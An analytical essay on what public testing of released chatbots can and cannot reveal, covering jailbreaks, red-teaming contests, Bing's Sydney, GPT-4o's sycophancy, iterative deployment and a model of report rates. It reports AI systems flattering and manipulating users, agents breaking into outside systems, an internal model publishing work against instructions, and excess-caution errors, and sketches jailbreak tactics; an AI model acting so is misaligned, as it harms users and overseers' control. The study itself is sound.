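# What public testing of released chatbots cannot reveal

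## How the public tests chatbots after release

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes replies based on patterns in vast amounts of text. Its developer tests it before release, and millions of strangers use it afterwards. Some of them try to make it fail, others run into a failure during an ordinary request, and a few of each post what they saw. Public probing is this unorganised testing by users. Nobody assigns the work or keeps a record of what people have already tried, yet it has become an informal audit of the most capable AI models.

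The practice took off when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users of Twitter and Reddit shared screenshots of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give answers its developer meant it to refuse. Some jailbreaks were simple. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a post from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes safeguards that failed when a user phrased a forbidden request kindly. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people that winter, starting with the most active posters. Most were motivated by curiosity and fun, along with some worry about the harm the models might do. They included research scientists, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. They built on one another's work so freely that a few accounts became a resource for the developers too. At least 24 of the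 28 were men, partly because most of the women and other non-male practitioners the researchers approached did not agree to an interview. Still, people who test chatbots in public are self-selected, and their interests affect which problems they find.

### Organised forms of testing

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, and the testers are usually appointed. The term comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. A US executive order of October 2023, quoted in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Inie and her co-authors also apply the term to the hobbyists, but appointed teams work differently. They have a target, often get access before release, and report to someone who expects their findings. However,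 they tend not to use the system as ordinary people do. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for faults and pays for qualifying reports. Company-run contests are similar, and their terms can be narrow. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes one that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked researchers to get past eight levels of questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and above all wanted a single input that would work consistently. A user who tests a chatbot outside an organised effort is given no such instructions and may never think of the subject.

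A formal audit is more systematic. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) adopts a definition in which an auditor repeatedly queries an algorithm and uses its output to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects on the world. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, which allows comparison between models. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) includes among its eight lessons that red-teaming "is not safety benchmarking". A red-teamer or a user with a screenshot can show that a failure is possible, but that alone doesn't show how often it happens. ITPro Today made the same complaint about anecdotes of AI gone wrong.

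### From biased algorithms to Sydney

Software companies relied on their users to find faults long before chatbots. Singh and colleagues trace the practice to the mid-2000s, when web companies began to release products early and fix them while people were using them, and to a slogan from open-source programming: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The slogan was about programs whose code anyone could read, whereas users of a chatbot, like users of most commercial algorithms, see only its output.

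People can still learn a good deal about a system from everyday use. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collected 15 cases in which people noticed biased or harmful behaviour while using a system and then looked into it. The paper's title is its name for this practice. It argues that everyday users bring situations and backgrounds that a test team lacks. One product team spent many months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, and learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

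Two of the 15 cases concern the algorithm Twitter used to crop images for previews. In September 2020 a user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and the preview showed only him. Other users then ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When someone suggested that the algorithm favoured McConnell's red tie, another test with the ties swapped gave the same result. The press reported the story and Twitter promised changes. In January 2019 another user had pointed out that, in a picture of two women and two men, the algorithm had cut off only the women's heads. Hardly anyone joined in, and nothing came of it. The users who started the two investigations had similarly large followings. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may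 have made users more alert in 2020, but they leave the difference as an open question.

With chatbots, the episode that made public probing famous came in February 2023. Microsoft had opened a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to a limited group of users. Within days the bot was insisting to testers that the year was 2022 and telling those who corrected it to change their attitude, as Fortune (2023) reported. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, says in The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023) that he began his own test after seeing such screenshots go round. Over two hours the bot told him that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that his marriage was unhappy. The newspaper put the story on its front page, and Microsoft limited the number of exchanges a user could have with the bot. Its chief technology officer, Kevin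 Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". (Users' complaints had a similar effect in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter people.)

A user had already reported much the same behaviour. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a post on Microsoft's own support forum, dated 23 November 2022, in which Deepa Gupta, a user in India, said that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". The Microsoft representative who replied seems not to have understood him. The post became news only in February, when a data specialist noticed it after Roose's story. Mollman could not confirm that the replies Gupta quoted were genuine, but they resemble those Roose received, and Microsoft acknowledged that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020. Scott may well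 have been right about the lab, but the public also overlooked the behaviour for almost three months, even though Gupta's report was on Microsoft's website.

That August, at DEF CON, a large computer security conference, 2,244 people spent two and a half days trying to make eight language models misbehave. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the developers who supplied the models. The White House helped design the event. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House's science office, notes that participants came from 16 community colleges as well as from the hacker community. Members of the public did the testing, but the organisers set the 21 topics and kept the transcripts of over 17,000 conversations. The organisers could therefore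 study failures that no one would have thought worth posting.

According to the organisers' summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful attacks were hard to tell apart from normal requests. A participant who spoke with authority on a subject could get the model to agree with a false statement, so an innocent user who does the same may talk a model into telling them what they want to hear. Unlike the DEF CON contestants, who were looking for such errors, a user at home who gets the answer they hoped for has little reason to suspect one.

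### Four steps to public discovery

Four things must happen before the public knows of a failure. Someone must give the model an input that triggers it, someone must recognise the output as a failure, that person must post it, and people able to check or correct it must take the post seriously. Shen and colleagues describe a similar sequence, from initiation through awareness raising and testing to some form of remedy, but their first phase begins when a user has already noticed something. Triggering and recognising are worth separating for chatbots because a user can see a failure without noticing anything wrong. Since all four steps are necessary, a low chance of any one is enough to keep a failure hidden.

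A failure from February 2026 easily passed all of them. A user posted a question asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four chat assistants in the post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Almost anyone who asked the question could trigger the mistake. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, put a version of the question to seven models whose inner probabilities outsiders can read directly. At a distance of 100 metres, six of the seven favoured walking in all six phrasings, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Recognising the mistake took no expertise, and a sceptical reader could repeat the test in seconds. The question was also easy and safe to post, since it fits on one line and gives away nothing private or dangerous. A more thorough follow-up evaluation of 53 models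 found only five that answered correctly every time. On social media, AI sceptics took the result as confirmation that the technology is not so intelligent after all, according to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*.

Researchers then turned the joke into benchmarks, which show how much a single post leaves out. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 tasks in which some basic condition goes unmet, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with numbers that invite calculation. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight managed less than 30%. Those figures do not measure how common the fault is in daily life, because the researchers deliberately kept items that made a model fail. Models that had noticed the problem but gone along with it anyway could often state the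 relevant fact once the distracting task was removed. A screenshot of a wrong answer cannot show whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to apply it.

A model that answers "drive" to the viral car-wash question may have recognised that the car must be there, or it may simply favour driving. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by one small fact, so that the hidden condition applies in only one version. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, for example, walking is fine. When the condition was absent, the ten models they tested still chose the more cautious action in 12% to 39% of trials, against about 10% for human raters. All ten made this error more often than they overlooked a condition that applied, although they still got some questions of the car-wash type wrong. The viral post missed this excess caution, and people are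 unlikely to share examples of it because advice to take a short, needless drive looks sensible.

The fourth step depends a good deal on luck and timing. Gupta's complaint stopped there, and so did the picture of the women without heads, while very similar reports went on to make headlines. The first three steps depend more on the kind of failure, which makes it possible to sort failures into classes. A failure class is a group of failures that share a reason for being easy or hard to discover. Six classes seem likely to stop early:

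- Hazardous capabilities, abilities that could help someone cause mass harm with a pathogen or a cyberattack, tend to stop at posting, because a responsible finder has reason to keep quiet and so does a malicious one.
- Private harms, such as a conversation that deepens a user's mental illness, also tend to stop at posting, since the person who could show the conversation may be ashamed, unwell or dead.
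- Slow effects, for instance a gradual loss of skill or a drift in opinion, tend to stop at recognition, because no single reply looks wrong.
- Rarely tried inputs stop at triggering: if nobody types the words that set off the failure, there is nothing to see.
- Errors that look right stop at recognition, as when a user asks a medical or legal question precisely because they do not know the answer.
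- Behaviour in deployments the public cannot see, including a developer's use of a model inside its own company, stops at triggering as far as the public is concerned, because outsiders have no way to supply the input.

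## The case for learning from public release

Despite these obstacles, OpenAI treats release as one of its main ways of finding a model's faults. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, it releases successive models to learn from their use and correct faults as they appear. Sam Altman, its chief executive, defended the policy at the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a *New York Times* story, he said that the only known way to make AI safe is to face reality. The policy was controversial at first, but *Ten years*, an OpenAI anniversary post, ranks it among the company's best decisions and says it has become the industry standard.

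### OpenAI's argument

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls that worry misplaced but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all mental tasks, to arrive in a single leap. In that case, experience with weaker systems would teach little about the one that mattered, and a developer could only practise by treating each model with more caution than it seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If that is right, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

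OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never perfectly match actual use. On this reasoning, extra months of private testing would mostly cover situations that the testers already had in mind. OpenAI had let staff make limited use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and they saw it do unwanted things that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use.

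OpenAI's earlier statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for a gradual transition, in which people and governments have time to see what the systems do, adapt and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". A company that worked in private for years would eventually release a much stronger model to people who had never used a weaker one, and they would encounter at once all the faults that testing had missed.

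Altman writes that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. Releases can also be gradual. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) describes one in September 2026. Later that month the company decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The argument for learning from release is therefore about the faults that remain after a model has passed such checks.

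### What users know that experts do not

A second argument, made by Shen and colleagues, is that everyday users have experience that test teams lack. People who build AI products have noticed this too. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* reports interviews with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had asked users to help test their AI products. Ten had also run tests within their own teams, and they described large gaps. One worked with images from all over the world, full of local signs and languages that no single team could know. Another worked on a language product although none of its developers spoke the language. A third team, a group of white people, wrote profiles of imagined users but could not learn from these profiles how Black artists saw the product.

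Going to real users helped teams find problems. Crowd workers found many offensive sentences that one company's language models had failed to flag. Another team, which was building a tool to predict who would donate to an institution, talked to past donors from minority backgrounds, realised that its database was "full of rich white people", and changed its whole approach.

The practitioners found it harder to get their companies to act on what users told them. A single objection to a sentence everyone else accepted may be the most valuable report, because the objector may belong to the group the sentence insults. But developers wanted to know what percentage of users agreed. When one practitioner could offer only "a complex story", a manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". Eight of the 12 said companies prioritised some users' complaints over others. One of them expected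 a business team to favour researchers from a major institute over a single user from a community college, and attributed this to "yelling power".

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, tested how much users could find with some help. They gave 45 students at a US university 40 minutes with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. The students could compare the results of two descriptions side by side and see which subjects others had already covered. They filed 164 reports, 74% of which involved comparisons. One student, who comes from Pakistan, saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Another got huge houses when asking for white people's houses and small ones when asking for African American people's.

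The researchers then showed the reports to ten practitioners who evaluate such systems professionally. All ten found insights that would help them reduce the harms. Several valued the students' explanations of why an image was harmful and to whom, which a simple rating leaves out. They also liked a forum in which the students discussed one another's findings. One practitioner said that if a report surprised other users, the developers could guess how people would react to the same image on Twitter and fix that problem first. However, the practitioners were reading about someone else's product, so they could only say what they would do with the reports. Nobody checked whether such reports lead to repairs, and dozens of the 164 reports were hard to interpret.

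The students also had more guidance than someone who tries a chatbot at home. They began with a presentation on bias and a set of examples, and they filled in a form about what they had seen and why it mattered. In an earlier trial with 11 members of the public, most did not draw on their own experience until the researchers told them to, although that experience is what experts lack. All 11 struggled to explain what was wrong with an image even when they sensed that something was. The students focused mostly on race and gender, which accounted for 141 of the 205 labels they attached to their reports to show which groups a fault affected. The study is good evidence that users can find harms outside the experts' experience, but it supports organised testing by users more than public probing.

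### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best evidence for learning from release is a fault that OpenAI's tests missed and its users noticed within days. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and by the next day everyone had it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them to please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

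Before release, OpenAI scored the update's answers to prepared questions. The results were generally good, but none of the offline tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who try out each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had explicitly told these testers to look for it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the unease of a few experienced testers and released the update.

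The fault probably came from a combination of training changes, one of which rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People often like a flattering answer when they see it on its own. That may also explain why the A/B test, which also counted thumbs-up ratings, did not reveal the problem.

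Users soon noticed the exaggerated flattery once they all had the update, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum responding to the company's first explanation, one user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. The user quoted the line "You are divine and chosen" and called this manipulation.

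OpenAI monitored early use of the update and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was fully withdrawn roughly five days after its release began. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

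A well-funded company had therefore missed a fault that was obvious to its customers, and it corrected the fault quickly once they had the model. The episode is a weaker example of a fault that nobody could have foreseen, because some of the testers had sensed it and the company overruled them. It also complicates the idea that users will notice what experts miss, since the users in the A/B test gave ratings that helped to get the update released. Perhaps they had too little time with the model, or perhaps they missed the problem because they were rating answers alone, whereas people who post screenshots can compare them and see that the model flatters everyone.

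### What has to be true

Much of the disagreement about iterative deployment concerns its premises. In the blog post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi judged OpenAI's statement strong given its assumptions but strongly disagreed with several of them. Learning from release works only if failures are visible, the harm they do at first is small and reversible, and someone reports them.

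People noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it was extravagant and appeared in ordinary conversations. In its account of the episode, OpenAI says that real-world use helps reveal changes in tone or style and other subtle or emerging problems, whereas it tests extensively before launch for known severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

Altman has been open about the second premise. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he argued the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them. In an interview with Politico, which appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he said society should put up with harms that are limited and understandable, but never with a risk of catastrophe. But a developer may not know beforehand which kind it is dealing with. Some of OpenAI's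 agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools and accounts, had gone out of control and broken into several companies and into government systems. 凤凰网 reports that Altman described these incidents at the DealBook Summit as lessons learned along the way.

Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done. The long-running model that OpenAI tested internally once published a research result on a public website, despite instructions to share it only within the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. No harm came of it, because the result was a faster way to train a small language model, but instructions for making something dangerous would have been just as hard to take back.

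OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits, and says it might then limit access to trusted users or controlled settings. The dispute is over how much evidence of danger the company should need before it holds a model back. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's 2025 statement leans towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Evidence that strong may arrive only after the harm has happened, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

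A service with hundreds of millions of users needs only a few who are willing to complain, and they lose nothing by complaining about flattery. Public complaints are also harder for a company to ignore than private ones, because they bring bad publicity. Half of the 12 practitioners in the interview study worried about such publicity from involving users, and one recalled people who looked for the worst output they could get and made it into a story for social media instead of reporting it to the company.

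### Who does the learning

The case for release combines two claims, that the public learns from it and that the provider does. OpenAI makes both in one sentence, saying that iterative deployment improves the understanding of safety and misuse and gives society time to adapt. Either can happen without the other. When the long-running model misbehaved inside OpenAI, the company learned a good deal without the public's involvement, and outsiders know about the failures only because OpenAI chose to describe them. Conversely, anyone could read Gupta's complaint about Sydney, but Microsoft seems to have missed the point.

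With GPT-4o, OpenAI and its users learned different things. Users could see the flattery but not the A/B results or the expert testers' doubts, so they could not know that the company had had some warning until they read OpenAI's second explanation. Willison (2025), a software developer, had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

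A provider can learn from its usage records even when nobody posts anything, so the claim about providers depends on fewer conditions than the claim about the public. But providers often have reason to keep what they learn to themselves. One practitioner in the interview study, who helped design a form for users to report harmful behaviour, said it would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us". A company could use such reports to repair its product without telling the people who had already relied on the faulty version.

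## The case that some failures stay hidden however many people look

The case against relying on public release to find failures starts with the users who run into one and never report it. If few users would notice a failure, and few of those would post about it, even a very large audience may produce no public report.

### How many reports to expect

Let N be the number of times people use a chatbot and t the chance that any one use triggers a particular failure. Let r be the chance that the user then recognises the failure, and s the chance that someone who has recognised it posts it. The expected number of public reports is

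N × t × r × s

Suppose, for illustration, that people use the chatbot 10 million times and that one use in 100,000 triggers the failure, so it occurs 100 times. If half of the affected users recognise it and a tenth of those post it, each occurrence has a 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% chance of being reported. The expected number of reports is therefore 100 × 0.05 = 5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

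Now suppose another failure also happens 100 times but is much harder to notice and to talk about. If only one affected user in 100 recognises it, and only one in 100 of those posts about it, the expected number of reports falls to 0.01, and the chance of even one report is about 1%.

More users make a report more likely. For a 95% chance of at least one report, the expected number of reports has to be about three. The first failure reaches that level after 6 million uses and the second after 3 billion. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so six uses each would be enough for the second. Small chances alone therefore can't hide a failure from that many users for long. For a failure to stay hidden, one of the chances must be zero or extremely small, or whatever keeps one user quiet must keep the others quiet too, or people must ignore the report.

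### What silence proves

People often reason that if a product had a serious fault, they would have heard about it by now. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* sets out the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's five conditions for this inference to be reliable. Some source must be disposed to report on the subject, it must reliably uncover and publish such information, it must have had enough time to do so, and it must have reported nothing. The person drawing the conclusion must also be someone who would have come across a report.

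The paper illustrates this with two imagined cases. A woman in Manhattan hears a co-worker say that Canada has declared war on the United States, and she rightly dismisses the claim because the newspapers have not mentioned it. A white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason, and he dismisses that claim on the same grounds. He is wrong to do so, because his newspapers do not reliably cover the subject. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) defends the general principle that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, provided that the source would nearly always supply the evidence if the claim were true.

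Suppose someone thinks each of the two chatbot failures above is 50% likely to exist, and then hears no reports of either over 10 million uses. If a failure does not exist, there will be no reports, leaving false ones aside. If the failure that users notice and post fairly often does exist, the chance of no reports is only about 0.6%, so the probability that it exists drops from 50% to under 1%. For the failure that users rarely notice or post, the chance of no reports is about 99% even if it exists, so the probability drops only to about 49.75%.

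Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to formal tests. Under a standard statistical rule, the rule of three, a harm that never appears in n independent trials has a rate below about 3 in n, with 95% confidence. For public probing, the rule limits only the rate of reports. Ten million uses without a report suggest that fewer than 3 uses in 10 million lead to one. If users report one occurrence in 20, the failure has probably happened fewer than 60 times, but if they report only one in 10,000, it may have happened as many as 30,000 times.

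Interpreting a clean result therefore requires knowing how often the procedure would have caught the fault. Kaur recommends measuring this on a model known to have the fault. Public probing has no equivalent, since a company is unlikely to release a dangerous model to see whether people complain. The values of r and s are therefore guesses, and anyone confident that the public would have noticed is guessing that both are high.

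An executive at Microsoft made this mistake about Sydney, the Bing chatbot that insulted its users. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin tweeted that it had been "running in several markets for a year with no one complaining". But Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that people had complained on Microsoft's own forum, and that one had written that the bot should be removed or completely fixed. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Goldberg's last condition failed here, because the reports existed but had not reached him.

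### When users resemble one another

The formula gives the right expected number only if each probability is measured among the people who reached that step. Suppose 100 people run into a failure, 50 of them recognise it, and 10 of the 100 would post about any failure they recognised. If the two traits are unrelated, there will be about five reports. But there will be ten if all the posters are among the 50 who recognise the failure, and none if they are all among the other 50. An estimate of s taken from users in general can therefore be badly wrong for a particular failure.

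The 99% figure also assumes that users act independently. Suppose instead that the subject has a one-in-five chance of becoming popular, and that users post 25 reports if it does and none otherwise. The expected number of reports is still five, but the chance of at least one is now 20%, and seeing no reports lowers a 50% belief that the failure exists only to about 44%.

Kaur describes how test sets built from a few templates contain fewer independent tests than prompts. If the prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the set provides only as much information as independent prompts numbering about 29% of its size. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial. Likewise, thousands of users who copy the same jailbreak are running far fewer than thousands of separate tests.

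There is some evidence that testers crowd together in this way. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six early red-teaming exercises, including those for Bing Chat and GPT-4 and the one at DEF CON. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and concentrated on easy attacks. Some kept targeting the same kind of weakness because it worked. Risks that took more effort to explore may have gone untested.

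People at home do not have a time limit, and Feffer and colleagues thought that a crowd with more resources and open-ended instructions might test a wider range of behaviour. None of the six exercises had tried this. Their evidence is a reason to doubt that ten times as many testers will find ten times as much. But human testers can still be useful, because in every exercise red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

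Organisers' instructions can also narrow a search. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 228 exercises and methods, concludes that instructions limit the harms an exercise can reveal. Public probing has no instructions, but a viral screenshot may have a similar effect by showing many people what to try next.

According to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the harms that standard benchmarks miss are concentrated in languages other than English and in non-Western settings. Public discussion of chatbots may well miss the same harms. Sydney's behaviour, for instance, became a scandal only when Americans encountered it.

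Ordinary use does, however, cover more than a benchmark in one respect. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. Users can also speed up discovery by influencing one another. Once somebody had posted the cropped picture on Twitter, other users ran tests they would never have thought of alone. This tendency to follow one another can also delay the first report and then increase the number of later ones.

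### Cannot, unlikely or too late

To say that public probing misses a kind of failure can mean that the public cannot find it. One of the chances in the formula is then zero, so adding users makes no difference. The clearest example is a failure in a model that a company uses only internally. A single genuine discovery by the public would refute this kind of claim.

A weaker claim is that the public could find these failures but is unlikely to. A larger audience would then improve the chances, and a single discovery would be little evidence for or against the claim. Testing it requires knowing how many similar failures the public has missed, and that information usually has to come from another source.

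The public may also find the failure too late. On average, a failure occurs 1 ÷ (r × s) times for each report, regardless of the number of users. That is 20 times for the failure that users readily notice and post, and 10,000 times for the one they rarely do.

If the chatbot is used a million times a day, the failure that users rarely notice or post occurs ten times a day, and the first report takes 1,000 days on average. On a service a hundred times as busy, the first report takes ten days on average, but by then the failure has occurred about 10,000 times. More users bring the report sooner without reducing the harm that comes before it. That harm may be acceptable when the failure is bad advice about a car wash, but even 20 occurrences are too many when the failure can kill someone.

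When critics say the public will find a failure too late, defenders of release sometimes respond as if the claim were that the public cannot find it at all. Sydney shows that users can discover and publicise strange behaviour that a company's own tests had not resolved, but not that they do so in time.

### Harms that a single reply does not settle

Data & Society, a research institute in New York, sent observers to DEF CON in 2023. In their policy brief *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues argue that red-teaming works well when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw. One DEF CON challenge was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. Over a thousand of the more than 2,000 submissions succeeded, and nobody had to debate whether a model had revealed the number.

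Fairness is harder to test because people can see the same output and disagree about whether it is fair. The brief also warns against treating red-teaming as a seal of approval. An exercise covers only the tests that people run, so it cannot guarantee that every interaction will be safe. The fixed list of challenges at DEF CON prevented participants from discovering problems that nobody had thought of.

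That last criticism does not apply to public probing, since users can try whatever they like. Friedler and colleagues say that a broad process open to outsiders can uncover unexpected failures. But people still disagree about what counts as a failure. Singh and colleagues recall that in February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Google had been trying to stop its image generator from showing, for example, only white men as chief executives. The pictures caused a controversy over how far a model should correct for historical bias. In such a case r is not really a single number, because some users see a failure where others see the model working properly.

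Singh and colleagues add that public red-teaming events let people judge systems that companies have already built but give them no say in systems still in development. This supports the claim that people discover failures too late, and it applies even more clearly to public probing, which begins at release.

Another difficulty is that some chatbots adapt to each user. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that such a system behaves in many different ways, depending on what a person has said and done before. Auditors usually test a model that has no memory of earlier conversations, for example by comparing its replies to prompts that differ only in a name or a dialect. Such a test will not reveal a harm that develops over weeks of conversation.

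Cha finds that this practice also assumes that members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way and that harm does not change over time. Neither assumption is safe, because two people from the same group may take the same reply differently, and someone who enjoys food recommendations based on their culture may later come to see the same recommendations as stereotyping. Some patterns are also invisible to the person they affect. Cha cites a study in which GPT recommended *Black Panther* more often to people with names associated with Black Americans, but a user who receives that recommendation sees only a popular film.

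Cha's criticism of audits applies only partly to public probing. Real users bring their own history to the chatbot, so they can trigger harms that a test without memory cannot. But a sceptic who types the same words into another account may get a harmless answer, and a user who wants to explain what went wrong may have to publish private conversations. This probably lowers both s and the chance that anyone will believe the user's report.

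Cha credits projects such as WeAudit with treating harm as something that depends on context. These projects let users audit a system together and report harms to practitioners, but they consult users only at certain points. Cha would prefer to let people mark a harmful reply during the conversation, if they wish. That would make reporting easier, although the reports might reach only the provider. Cha's article is a position paper with no experiment, so it gives reasons to expect that tests miss these harms but doesn't estimate how often. It also considers only harms that users can identify, and harms that nobody notices would be harder still to find.

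### Whether one loud report is enough

The main objection is that the public needs to find a failure only once. Millions of people may overlook it or keep quiet, but if one person posts a convincing example, everyone can learn of it. Kaur's analysis supports this up to a point. If someone else has reproduced a failure, that is strong evidence that the model is capable of it. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, such a finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the failure by 20. No realistic amount of silence about a very rare failure is equally strong evidence that the model is incapable of it.

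Sydney is a useful test case because the report that drew wide attention followed earlier ones that did not. Deepa Gupta's complaint of November 2022 was public, detailed and largely correct, and it included the bot's prediction that nobody would listen to him. Mollman reports that when the complaint resurfaced in February, the AI researcher Gary Marcus at first thought it was a hoax, because he could not believe that Microsoft had known so early and gone ahead. Strange behaviour is more newsworthy than an ordinary mistake, but it is also harder to believe when the only source is one stranger.

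Microsoft may not have ignored the complaints entirely. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) says that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix hostile responses, some of which users had posted on Microsoft's forum as early as November. That is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's statement that there had been no such negative feedback, unless the information had not reached every part of the company. The forum has since gone offline, and Willison, who linked to the thread in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023), now points readers to an archived copy.

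The formula includes the chance that someone posts a report but not the chance that people take it seriously. If that second chance is one in ten, people would take seriously an average of only 0.5 of the five expected reports of the more visible failure, and the chance that the public learns of the failure drops from 99% to about 39%. A journalist with a large readership is much more likely to be taken seriously than a stranger on a support forum, so the public's chance of learning about a failure depends heavily on who runs into it.

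One report is most likely to be enough when other people can check it, as they could with the car-wash question. They can't do that with a report about one person's long private conversation. Checking a report that a chatbot gave instructions for a weapon is dangerous, because anyone who repeats the test successfully ends up with the instructions.

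## Whether people who find dangerous capabilities make them public

Anyone who gets instructions for a weapon from a chatbot can't post them as proof without giving them to every reader. In April 2026, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* showed how several scientists had dealt with this problem by giving the newspaper more than a dozen conversations with chatbots and holding a good deal back.

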